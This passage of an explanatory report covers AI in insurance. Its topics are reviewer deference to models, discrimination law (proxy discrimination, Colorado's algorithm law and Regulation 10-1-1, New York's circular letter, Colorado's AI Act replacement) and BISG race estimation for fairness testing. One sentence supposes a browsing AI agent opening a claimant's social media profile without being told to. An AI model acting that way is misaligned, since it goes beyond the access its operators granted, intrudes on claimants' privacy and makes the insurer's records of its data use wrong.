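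- Experts disagree among themselves. Pairs of claims experts gave the same answer on about 91% of individual judgments, so a reviewer who disagrees with the model cannot be sure that the model is the one in error.
- Some errors consist of an absence. To catch an approval that rests on a missing fact, the reviewer has to notice what the file does not contain.

Reviewers may defer to a model even if they could spot its errors by looking. To measure deference, researchers would have to give adjusters the same files with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one, under normal time pressure, and count how often the wrong suggestion changed the decision. Without such a result, an insurer cannot assume that adding a reviewer to a 98% accurate model removes most of the 2,000 errors.

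The other large gap is the lack of real claim files. *InsClaimBench* uses synthetic files and acknowledges that original ones may contain missing, inconsistent or conflicting evidence. Real files also change as new documents arrive, and the benchmark suggests why this matters by changing one fact and asking the model again. When the new fact should have changed a judgment the model had first made correctly about part of a claim, the model failed to revise it correctly in 29–40% of cases.

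## What makes discrimination unfair in insurance law?

An insurer's surcharges, delays and mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups of customers than on others. Whether that breaks the law depends on the state, the line of insurance and whether the insurer is setting a price or handling a claim. In most states, a price difference is unfair if expected cost does not justify it. Colorado and New York have added standards for insurers' use of AI and outside data, under which the effect on protected classes also counts. Protected classes are groups that share a trait, such as race or religion, that the law shields from discrimination.

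### Prices should follow expected cost

Insurers have to sort people by risk. If a company charged every driver the same price, careful drivers could get a better deal elsewhere, those who cost more to insure would stay, and the company would have to raise its prices. State rating laws therefore allow price differences but forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, quotes the NAIC's model rating law for property and casualty insurance, which says unfair discrimination exists when, after allowing for practical limitations, price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses."

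This definition has little to do with prejudice. In Chibanda's example, an insurer that charged owners of red cars more, without data showing that those cars cost more to insure, would be discriminating unfairly even if red cars were equally popular with every demographic group. A young driver who pays twice as much as her mother has no complaint under this rule if drivers her age cost twice as much to insure.

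An insurer need not know why a characteristic predicts claims. *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) describes a 1983 Florida case in which the state regulator tried to ban sex, marital status and scholastic achievement as rating factors, arguing that they had no causal link to losses. The appeals court rejected the argument, holding that the most equitable factors are the most actuarially sound ones. Actuarial standards also accept correlation without proof of cause. The American Academy of Actuaries has pointed out that even a driver's past accidents do not cause her future ones.

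That tolerance suits machine learning, which finds correlations that nobody has proposed a reason for. In 2020 an NAIC task force advised regulators who review predictive models to obtain a "rational explanation" for each variable, meaning a plausible account of how it relates to the risk of loss that an educated layperson could understand. Insurers would have trouble giving such an explanation for text embeddings like those used for pricing in Blier-Wong's experiment.

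### Traits that insurers may not use

States bar insurers from using some traits even when those traits predict cost. NAIC (2024) slides describe policymakers barring certain factors "without regard to actuarial soundness," and barring others only as the sole basis for classifying people or denying coverage. Bans on rating by race, religion and national origin are widespread. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, in *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, collected the laws of 51 US jurisdictions and found that they vary greatly by trait and by line of insurance. In personal auto insurance, Chibanda found that some states prohibit any use of race in rating, while others restrict its use only in decisions such as renewal or cancellation.

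The bans make insurers' predictions somewhat less accurate, as legislators intended. According to *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020), insurers once commonly discriminated against victims of domestic violence, who were at greater risk of death, injury and property damage. Many states now forbid this. California and several other states also prohibit auto insurers from pricing by sex, although young women tend to drive more safely than young men. Prince and Schwarcz point out that such bans would be unnecessary if they covered only traits that do not predict risk, because the general rule already excludes those.

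Insurers generally do not collect data on race, religion or national origin, so they are unlikely to break these bans openly. The harder cases involve permitted data that act as proxies for these traits.

### Intent, effect and proxies

Many auto insurers use a credit-based insurance score, a number calculated from a person's credit record, to predict claims. The same score could be discriminatory in several ways:

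- In intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, the insurer adopts the score because it wants to charge Black drivers more.
- In disparate impact, the insurer adopts the score for a neutral reason, but the surcharges fall more heavily on Black drivers.
- In proxy discrimination, the score is useful to the insurer at least partly because it stands in for race. Prince and Schwarcz treat this as a subset of disparate impact, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

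A disparate impact can be partly a proxy effect. Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of drivers, and 40% of group A have low scores, against 20% of group B. Drivers with low scores cost 25% more to insure, so the insurer charges them 25% more. The average surcharge is then 10% in group A and 5% in group B, which is a disparate impact.

The next step is to compare drivers with low and high scores within each group. If those with low scores still cost 25% more, the score's predictive power does not come from group membership. If they cost only 20% more, the other five points are proxy discrimination, which arises because the score helps identify members of group A, who cost more for reasons that the insurer's data do not capture.

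The Federal Trade Commission ran tests of this kind on credit-based scores in 2007. Chibanda reports that the scores predicted risk within racial, ethnic and income groups, so they were not simply a substitute for race. Controlling for race, ethnicity and income reduced the scores' effect on predicted risk but did not eliminate it. The scores therefore acted partly as a proxy, which is probably usual for a factor that reflects both a person's habits and circumstances.

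A variable can also be a proxy for one trait while having only a disparate impact on another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts early death because it suggests a family history of these variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Black customers would also pay more on average, but race would not be why membership predicts early death.

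Groups involved in insurance policy disagree over whether proxy discrimination requires intent. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, announced a definition in March 2021 (NCOIL, 2021) that requires intent, according to Chibanda. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, also uses a definition that requires intent. *Matching Rate to Risk*, from the mutual insurers' trade association NAMIC, treats the claim that a factor is a proxy for race as an accusation that insurers mean to discriminate. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, counts unintentional proxies as proxy discrimination too.

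Whether proxy discrimination applies to AI depends largely on how it is defined. A machine learning model given thousands of variables can find a proxy that nobody at the insurer knows about. Under a definition that requires intent, the insurer would not be discriminating by proxy, even if it charged the same prices as a competitor that chose the variable on purpose.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado passed the first law of its kind in 2021. Its definition of unfair discrimination is in the section of the Colorado Revised Statutes titled *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*. It covers the use of external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), such as credit scores, social media habits and court records, and of algorithms or predictive models that draw on them. That use is unfair discrimination if it meets three conditions:

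- The data or model has a correlation with a protected trait. The statute lists race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.
- The use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
- The negative outcome goes beyond its "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," which takes in losses and the costs of underwriting.

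Intent is not an element. The state's insurance commissioner writes the rules on how insurers must comply, one type of insurance at a time.

New York's Department of Financial Services took a different route in July 2024 with a circular letter, which sets out what it expects of insurers that use ECDIS or AI systems in underwriting and pricing. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, a law firm's summary, describe a three-step inquiry:

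1. The insurer assesses whether the data or system produces disproportionate adverse effects for similarly situated customers in a protected class. If there is no initial sign of such an effect, it can stop.
2. If there is, the insurer assesses whether a legitimate and lawful rationale explains the difference. If none does, it must change the system and start again.
3. If there is a rationale, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and documents the search. If it finds one, it should change the system and return to the first step. If it finds none, it repeats the search at least once a year.

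The letter also keeps the older rule that insurers should be able to show that outside data are based on accepted actuarial standards and on actual or reasonably anticipated experience, and that the data have a statistically significant and rational relationship to the risk. In a separate proxy assessment, insurers check how strongly the data correlate with protected traits. If there is a correlation, they also check whether a legitimate business purpose requires using the data.

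| Element | Traditional cost rule | Colorado's definition | New York's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Rates | Marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement methods and claims management | Underwriting and pricing |
| Methods covered | Any | Outside consumer data, and algorithms or models that use them | Outside consumer data and AI systems |
| Harm | A price difference between customers | A disproportionately negative outcome for people with a protected trait | A disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers in a protected class |
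| Justification | Matching differences in expected losses and expenses | An outcome no worse than the reasonable correlation to the insurance practice | A legitimate and lawful rationale |
| Search for alternatives | Not required | Not part of the definition | Required, and repeated at least yearly |

The credit score example can come out differently under each standard. In a state that allows credit scores, the 25% surcharge satisfies the traditional rule because it matches a 25% difference in cost. (California, Hawaii and Massachusetts prohibit the use of credit scores in auto insurance.)

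The score correlates with group membership and group A pays more on average, so the result under Colorado's statute depends on the third condition. The surcharge is not excessive if it is compared with the overall difference in cost, but it is five points too high if it is compared with the difference within each group, which is 20%. The statute does not specify which comparison to use, and that choice determines whether its definition covers proxy discrimination or only surcharges that cost does not support.

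In New York, assuming the letter covers the model, much depends on who counts as similarly situated. If only drivers with the same score do, everyone in the example is treated equally and the inquiry ends at the first step. Few practices would fail the test on that reading, so comparing drivers who are alike in other respects, such as driving record, seems more plausible. The insurer could then cite the cost data as its rationale, but it would have to look for an alternative, such as readings from a device in the car, which might predict claims nearly as well with a smaller gap between the groups. The letter sets no statistical thresholds, so the insurer has to judge how large an effect matters and how much accuracy it can reasonably give up.

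The New York inquiry resembles the test that US courts have used in employment cases since 1971. In a lawsuit, the person who claims discrimination has to prove the adverse effect and, if the company justifies its practice, show that a less discriminatory one would serve the same interest. A policyholder could rarely do this with a pricing model she has never seen. The letter instead makes the insurer responsible for both tasks before it uses the system. Consumer Reports (2024), commenting on the draft letter, described this as a proactive duty to search for and implement less discriminatory algorithms.

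### The argument over disparate impact

Most state insurance law does not include a disparate impact test. In *Ojo v. Farmers* (2011), for example, the Texas Supreme Court held that the state's law does not consider whether a neutral factor disproportionately affects protected groups (Schwarcz 2020, *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*). The federal Fair Housing Act may allow disparate impact claims against home insurers, but these claims face obstacles, including the priority that the McCarran-Ferguson Act gives to state insurance law. In 2014 a federal court in Illinois sent the housing department's disparate impact rule back to the department because it had not adequately answered insurers' objections, according to the law firm Pullman & Comley. Chibanda wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet won a disparate impact lawsuit against an insurer.

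Shapo, a lawyer who has also worked as an insurance regulator, describes and defends state law as a two-step system. Insurers match prices to expected cost, and legislatures then make exceptions for particular factors after studying them. "There is no third step," he writes. The NAIC took a similar position in a 1996 brief to the Supreme Court, arguing that disparate impact would overthrow state laws that let insurers use rational, neutral guidelines.

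Shapo's practical worry is that a general test would let regulators challenge every neutral factor without a clear line between lawful and unlawful ones. He cites a 2020 discussion at the NAIC, in which the chair of its AI working group suggested that insurers might replace the age of a house, a factor that can disadvantage minority communities, with the condition of its roof and wiring. Shapo accepts that regulators may study the age of houses as a specific factor, but objects to an open-ended mandate to demand substitutes. The example does not help his case much, because the condition of the roof and wiring is closer to the hazard and might well predict losses better.

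Another argument is that an insurer that ignores real differences in risk can collect too little to pay its claims, as happened to nineteenth-century societies that sold life insurance without regard to age. Shapo also cites a Missouri insurance department study which found that higher payouts seemed to fully explain higher rates in urban areas.

Schwarcz replies that insurers do not always price by risk. Some charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, and he believes this is relatively common in parts of the auto and home insurance markets. Insurers cannot defend that practice as cost-based. Even where prices follow risk, another method might preserve most of the accuracy with less harm. He proposes a modified disparate impact test, in which a factor is legitimate if it still predicts claims after controlling for protected traits. In the credit score example, the insurer could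 keep a 20% surcharge but not the full 25%.

This proposal answers much of the solvency argument, because insurers could still use most of what they know about risk. But drivers with low scores would pay somewhat less than their group's expected losses, and other drivers would make up the difference. The existing bans on using race and sex have the same effect, so the disagreement is about how far legislatures meant those bans to go.

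Prince and Schwarcz argue that the bans fail unless they also cover proxies. A model that cannot use a predictive trait will use data that correlate with it, and if the obvious proxies are removed, it will use less obvious ones. For example, a model without data on genetic test results or visits to genetic counselors might use membership of an online community. Banning factors one by one, as Shapo recommends, therefore cannot stop a model from using other proxies.

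They also think that the ordinary disparate impact test would fail. Shapo fears that it would outlaw too much, but they expect insurers to pass it easily. A proxy by definition helps to predict something legitimate, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that another method predicts as well. Schwarcz's modified test avoids this problem by requiring insurers to show that the factor works independently of the protected trait.

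Prince and Schwarcz discuss several remedies, including a list of permitted factors. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary premiums only by family size, location, age and smoking. California's Proposition 103 similarly limits auto insurers to factors that the law or the insurance commissioner has approved. Such lists leave a pricing model little room to find proxies for protected traits, but they also remove most of the benefit of using AI. The other remedies require data on customers' protected traits, explanations of how models work, models that statistically remove the influence of those traits, or a plausible causal link between each factor and the outcome.

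Controlling for race requires some information about race. Shapo notes that insurers do not collect it, avoid trying to find it out, and in some cases may not lawfully know it. Schwarcz would require insurers to collect and publish data on customers' protected traits, as mortgage lenders already do. New York's regulator says in its letter that it does not expect insurers to collect more data, but it encourages them to use accepted statistical methods to infer membership of a protected class where they can.

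### Why claims handling is different

Nearly all of this debate is about prices. Suppose the Connecticut driver pays $900 a year for car insurance and her neighbor pays $1,400 because the insurer expects the neighbor to have more accidents. Each has a $500 deductible and then a covered crash that causes $4,200 of damage, so the insurer owes each of them $3,700. The neighbor has already paid for her higher risk through her premium, so paying her less or making her wait longer would in effect charge her twice.

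Actuarial justification is therefore mostly irrelevant to slower or harsher claims handling. Insurers do make predictions when handling claims, mainly about fraud, because investigators cannot examine every claim. Such a prediction can justify checking a claim, but not paying less on a valid one. Even a fraud score that is accurate on average delays some honest claimants, and if those delays fall mostly on one group, the insurer cannot defend them by citing the cost of insuring that group.

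Health coverage has a similar problem. Chibanda describes an algorithm from the health company Optum that selected patients for additional care partly based on their past healthcare costs. Researchers found that it gave Black patients artificially low scores because they typically spend less on health care than white patients. A system that decides who gets care should predict need rather than cost, which is what a pricing model is meant to predict.

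When an insurer uses a language model, the claimant's own words can also become a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz mention that AI could infer a protected trait from the language people use in social media posts. Suppose the driver learned English as an adult, and a language model rates her written account of the crash for suspicion of fraud. If her insurer instructed the model to rate accounts that sound foreign as more suspicious, it would be discriminating intentionally. If the model instead flagged accounts that omit the time or place, and people writing in a second language omitted these more often, the result would be a disparate impact. Calling claimants to ask for the missing fact might then be a less discriminatory alternative to investigating them.

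If a claimant's phrasing raised the score only because it revealed her national origin, the model would be using phrasing as a proxy for national origin. The company might not notice, because the stated reason for the referral would be "inconsistent account." In the federal lawsuit *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners alleged a disparate impact from automated claims tools, though not from a language model.

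Of the three standards, only Colorado's expressly covers this situation. The NAIC model's definition of unfair discrimination in rating concerns price differences, and New York's letter covers only underwriting and pricing. Colorado's statute covers claims management and utilization management, but its wording fits pricing better, because "losses and costs for underwriting" are a poor measure of a three-week delay. One workable reading is that a group should face no more extra scrutiny than its rate of confirmed fraud supports, although that rate rises when investigators look harder at the group.

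Colorado's law also does not require insurers to test longstanding and well-established industry practices in settling claims, unless they are part of the testing of an algorithm or model that uses ECDIS as well. The driver's own letter to her insurer does not appear to be an external data source, so a language model that reads only the claim file may fall outside the law's ECDIS provisions. Another paragraph could still apply, because it forbids unfair discrimination in any insurance practice and does not mention external data.

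The insurer must also investigate the driver's claim reasonably, decide it within a reasonable time and explain any denial accurately, whatever her national origin. She can complain about a late or wrong decision under those duties without knowing how the insurer treated anyone else.

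## What does Colorado's insurance algorithm law require?

Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which opens by declaring that insurers increasingly use outside consumer data, along with algorithms and predictive models that draw on it. The act forbids unfair discrimination and orders the insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers must check for it. The state's Division of Insurance has required life, auto and health insurers to set up internal controls over such data. As of June 2026, it had not adopted the rules on testing, which would help show whether a particular model breaks the law.

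### What the statute forbids

Colorado's insurance algorithm law contains two prohibitions. Insurers may not unfairly discriminate based on race or another listed trait in any insurance practice, from marketing to claims management. They also may not use external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or an algorithm or predictive model that uses ECDIS, in a way that unfairly discriminates. The statute ties the second prohibition to the commissioner's rules, so insurers in lines without rules, such as home insurance, can argue that only the first applies.

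The act exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, but it covers business owners' policies and commercial general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race or any other protected trait.

The statute requires the commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance and insurance practice, after holding meetings for the different types and considering any effect on insurers' solvency. One reason for separate rules is that information routinely used in one type of insurance can be intrusive in another. Life insurers have long asked about blood pressure, but an auto insurer that bought such data would have to explain why. The statute therefore lets life insurers keep using medical information that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality. They need not test that information unless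 it is part of the testing of a model that also uses ECDIS.

Whatever the line, the rules must require each insurer to

- tell the commissioner which ECDIS it uses to develop and run its models;
- explain how it uses them;
- maintain a risk management framework designed to detect unfair discrimination;
- assess the results and report what it did to reduce the risk;
- have an officer attest that the framework is in continuous use.

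The rules must also give insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and let them use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared.

The Division must keep insurers' filings confidential. A customer who sues her insurer cannot obtain its filings from the Division or use them as evidence, but the commissioner can use them in an enforcement case and publish aggregated data.

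### What Regulation 10-1-1 adds

The Division's first rules, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for individual life insurance in November 2023. The Division proposed amendments on December 6, 2024 (Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025) and adopted the final version on August 20, 2025 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025). Since October 15, 2025, the regulation has also covered private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans.

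The Colorado Division of Insurance's amended *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* applies to insurers in these lines that use ECDIS, or models that use ECDIS, in any insurance practice. Each must have a framework for determining whether that use may cause unfair discrimination "with respect to race." This is much narrower than the statute, which also protects traits such as religion, sex and disability. The framework must also provide for correcting any discrimination found through the Division's testing requirements, so the duty to correct it has little practical effect until those requirements exist.

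**Principles and responsibility.** The insurer must write down the principles that guide its use of ECDIS and models. The board of directors or a board committee must oversee the framework. Senior managers must set the strategy and receive regular reports on performance and risks. The insurer also needs a working group from areas such as legal, underwriting, data science and customer service. The regulation does not list claims among these areas, even though it covers claims management. An insurer that uses a language model on claims would be wise to include its claims department.

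The insurer must keep an up-to-date inventory of its ECDIS and the models that use them, listing the version, purpose and outputs of each, and must explain any material change. It also needs written procedures for design, testing, use and monitoring, including checks for model drift (changes in performance over time). These procedures must ensure that the data are credible, relevant and suited to their purpose. The insurer must also have a process for ranking risks by their effect on customers, and must review the whole framework every year.

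Version control is awkward for an insurer that rents a language model, because the vendor can change the model without renaming it, as Simpson and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. The inventory entry would not show the change, so the insurer would have to rerun a fixed set of cases regularly to notice it.

**Vendors.** An insurer that buys data or models remains responsible for meeting every requirement and must document how it selects and oversees its vendors. A vendor may send documents directly to the Division, which allows it to keep trade secrets from the insurer.

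The insurer must have a process for handling complaints and questions about its use of ECDIS and models. After an adverse decision based on them, it must give customers the information they need "to take meaningful action", which it can do through its existing grievance and appeal procedures. The wording is unclear about whether customers receive this information automatically or only if they ask. If they have to ask, the requirement will not help those who do not suspect that a model was involved.

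Health insurers have an extra duty when external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or models that use them, inform a decision to refuse or change a request for care before or during treatment. A healthcare provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for that decision.

An insurer that breaks the regulation can face civil penalties, an order to stop, or the suspension or loss of its license.

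### Reports, and the missing tests

| | Life | Auto and health |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in force | November 14, 2023 | October 15, 2025 |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First full report due, and all framework documents available on request | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later reports | Every December 1 | Every July 1 |

The full report can be no longer than ten pages. It must give the title and qualifications of the people responsible for each requirement, and an officer must sign it to attest to compliance. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan instead.

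The regulation also requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, using methods that the Division sets. The Division was still working toward those methods in April 2025, when the American Academy of Actuaries, in *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025), commented on the Division's plan to collect data for an auto testing rule.

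The Division has therefore had to keep postponing the requirement. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), issued in October 2025, exempted life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but the Division expected descriptions in later reports. It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first full auto and health reports were due. The new version covers life, auto and health insurance and has no end date, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026). The waiver lasts in each line until the Division adopts testing rules for that line. As a result, the auto and health reports due in July 2026 could describe an insurer's committees, inventories and procedures without any evidence on whether its models treat racial groups differently.

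### Are the rules too prescriptive?

Life insurers, which the regulation covered first, have objected that it is too prescriptive, and the objection has some merit. The regulation lists 14 components, most of which require documents, and an insurer could produce all of the documents without making any model fairer. A small company that buys one risk score needs the same components as a national insurer with hundreds of models.

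But the statute itself requires the framework, the explanations and the officer's attestation, so the Division could not have dropped them. The Division has also left insurers considerable freedom in how they comply. The framework is "risk-based," so an insurer can put more effort into riskier models, and the working group includes only the relevant departments.

When insurers asked how to format their progress reports, the Division replied in its bulletins that they could use any format, according to AAIS's *Colorado Issues Bulletin Regarding Reports for Auto Insurers Using ECDIS* (2025). It gave much the same answer to insurers that asked how to attest that they use no ECDIS. These requests suggest that insurers also dislike uncertainty, and a looser rule would create more of it.

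Testing rules may prove more contentious than the paperwork, because a prescribed method could show that an insurer's model is unlawful.

### Which language models are covered?

A language model comes under Regulation 10-1-1 only if it uses ECDIS. Under the regulation, data count as ECDIS if the insurer uses them to add to or replace what it has traditionally relied on in underwriting or other work, or to draw conclusions about a customer's lifestyle. For all three lines, the examples include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, court records and biometric data. Risk scores derived from such data count too. The definitions differ in a few places:

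| | Life | Auto | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Included, unless directly related to mortality, illness or longevity | Not listed | Not listed |
| Driving data from a device | Not named | Included | Not named |
| Medical records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The lists are examples, so a source can count without appearing on them. Occupation also appears in the statute's list, so an auto insurer takes a risk by assuming it is exempt.

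Suppose the Connecticut driver had bought her policy in Colorado, and her insurer's language model reads only her claim file and recommends whether to pay. Adjusters have always used police reports, repair estimates and the customer's own account, so these do not supplement traditional practice, and the regulation probably does not cover the model. But neither the statute nor the regulation defines "external," and driving data count as ECDIS even if the insurer's own device collected them. The model would therefore be using ECDIS if the file contained such data, and possibly if it contained a court record from an earlier lawsuit.

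Her insurer could be exempt from the regulation only if it used no ECDIS anywhere. To claim the exemption, an insurer must have an officer sign a statement covering every insurance practice, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* (2025). An auto insurer that sets prices with credit scores cannot sign this, so it needs the framework whatever its claims model does. The only question about the claims model is whether the model belongs in the inventory.

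The same reasoning has a larger effect in health insurance. If a language model recommends denying coverage for surgery after reading only the patient's medical records and the plan's criteria, it uses no ECDIS, so this regulation would not require a healthcare provider to take ultimate responsibility.

If the model also searches the driver's social media, it uses ECDIS, because the definition lists social media habits. The insurer must put the model in its inventory, monitor it and be ready to handle complaints about it. An insurer that had previously attested to using no ECDIS must file a report before it starts using any. The insurer might argue that looking up a claimant online is a longstanding claims practice and so exempt from testing. That exemption fits an adjuster who checks one suspicious claim better than software that searches for every claimant, and the insurer would still have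 to meet the inventory and oversight requirements. An AI agent that can browse the web might also open a claimant's profile without being told to, which would make the insurer's inventory wrong. The insurer would have to block such sites or log every page the agent opens.

A vendor's risk score counts as ECDIS if the vendor derived it from the listed data or similar data. A fraud score built on credit records and purchasing habits clearly qualifies, and a language model that receives that score with the claim file uses ECDIS, even if it only writes a summary. The definition is less clear about a score built entirely from insurers' past claims, because past claims are not on the list and it is debatable whether they are "similar" to court records or credit scores. The insurer may not know what went into a score, but it remains responsible for its vendors, so it is safer to treat the score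 as ECDIS unless the vendor shows otherwise.

The definition does not make clear whether a pretrained model's training text counts as ECDIS. A developer trains such a model in advance on a large body of text, much of it from the web, which may include social media posts and court records. The statute requires insurers to report ECDIS used "in the development and implementation" of models. On a broad reading, the training text is therefore ECDIS, and every insurer that uses such a model in an insurance practice must comply with the regulation.

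The narrower reading seems better. The listed examples are facts about consumers that an insurer uses to judge them, whereas a developer chooses training text for a general purpose, and the insurer usually cannot find out what it contains. The broad reading would also require an insurer to list a tool that only corrects the grammar of its letters to customers. But the narrow reading leaves out a risk. A model could learn from web text to associate certain names or ways of writing with dishonesty, then apply that association to a claim file with no ECDIS in it. The general prohibition would still apply, but the regulation would not require the insurer to look for the problem.

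If the insurer trains the model further on files that contain credit scores or purchased lifestyle data, it would bring external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) into the model's development, while training on a collection of policy forms would not.

The statute defines an "algorithm" as a process that "informs human decision making." Read literally, this definition excludes a language model that denies a claim with no person involved. The model might still count as a predictive model, which calculates the probability of an outcome, and the insurer's use of ECDIS would be covered either way. A regulator would probably reject the literal reading because it would exempt the systems with the least human control.

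### Colorado's general AI Act

In 2024 Colorado also passed a general AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which is easy to confuse with the insurance law but never took effect. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems in several fields to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. President Trump criticized it as excessive state regulation in his December 2025 executive order on AI. In April 2026 the AI developer x.AI challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened in support of the challenge (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*).

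On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk management programs and annual impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. The new act covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers in insurance and other fields, such as employment and lending. A company must give notice that it uses such technology and, after an adverse outcome, explain the technology's role within 30 days. The consumer can also ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

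Insurers are largely exempt from the act, which deems an insurer compliant in its insurance business if it is subject to the requirements of the 2021 insurance law. Other insurers, such as title insurers, need only make the disclosures required after an adverse outcome, where these apply. Health insurers are also exempt as entities covered by the federal health privacy law, but they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. These exemptions do not cover an insurer's decisions about its own employees.

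The exemption leaves a gap. If a language model reads the Colorado driver's claim file and recommends a denial, it does what the new act regulates, because the act covers recommendations that affect how companies decide claims. But the act exempts her insurer on account of the 2021 law, whose rules probably do not cover a model that uses no ECDIS. She would have no right under either law to learn that the model was involved or to ask for human review. (A tool that only summarizes her file for an adjuster would be outside the new act in any case.)

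Home insurers may be in a similar position. They are subject to the 2021 statute, but the commissioner has issued no rules for them under it. The exemption refers to the statute's requirements, not the commissioner's rules, so it appears to cover home insurers now.

The new act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft of October 6 kept the January date. The office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated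 Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

A short amendment to the 2021 law may matter more to insurance customers. Since May 14, 2026, it has given the insurance commissioner explicit power to adopt or update rules on the notices and disclosures that insurers give consumers. The commissioner could use this power to require insurers to tell claimants when a language model helped decide their claims, but the amendment does not require the commissioner to act.

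## How are insurance models tested for unfair discrimination?

Analysts test an insurance model by comparing its results for different groups of customers and measuring how much of any gap remains after they allow for accepted risk factors. Insurers rarely know their customers' race, so analysts usually estimate it from names and addresses. Colorado drafted a test of this kind for life insurance in 2023 but had not adopted it by June 2026. Either errors in the race estimates or the choice of risk factors can determine whether a model passes.

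Suppose a life insurer approves or denies applications using a predictive model whose inputs include credit data. The insurer approves 900 of 1,000 White applicants (90%) and 820 of 1,000 Black applicants (82%).

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The insurer has no record of anyone's race. Lenders have a similar problem, because federal law generally bars them from collecting this information for loans other than mortgages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how federal regulators estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses in a series of auto-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with large financial consequences.

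Colorado's draft uses a version that adds the first name, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). For each racial group, the analyst multiplies three numbers:

- the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group;
- the share of the group's members who have her first name;
- the share of the group's members who live in her area.

Dividing a group's product by the sum of all the groups' products gives the probability that she belongs to it. With r for the group, s for the surname, f for the first name and g for the area, the formula is

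P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and her area contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. Only these ratios matter, so the White factors for first name and area can be set to 1. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black. The probability that she is Black is 2.4 ÷ (0.6 + 2.4), or 80%, up from 40% based on her surname alone.

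If an applicant has an estimated 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being White, an analyst can count her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one, or label her Black. According to *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article from the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, several commenters pointed out that Colorado's draft does not make clear which to do. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned the state's Division of Insurance that this choice, like the choice between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, could change the conclusion.

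The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where she lives. But relatives who share a surname often live near one another. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that such links make the estimates systematically inaccurate. The census data have flaws too. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their less common names.

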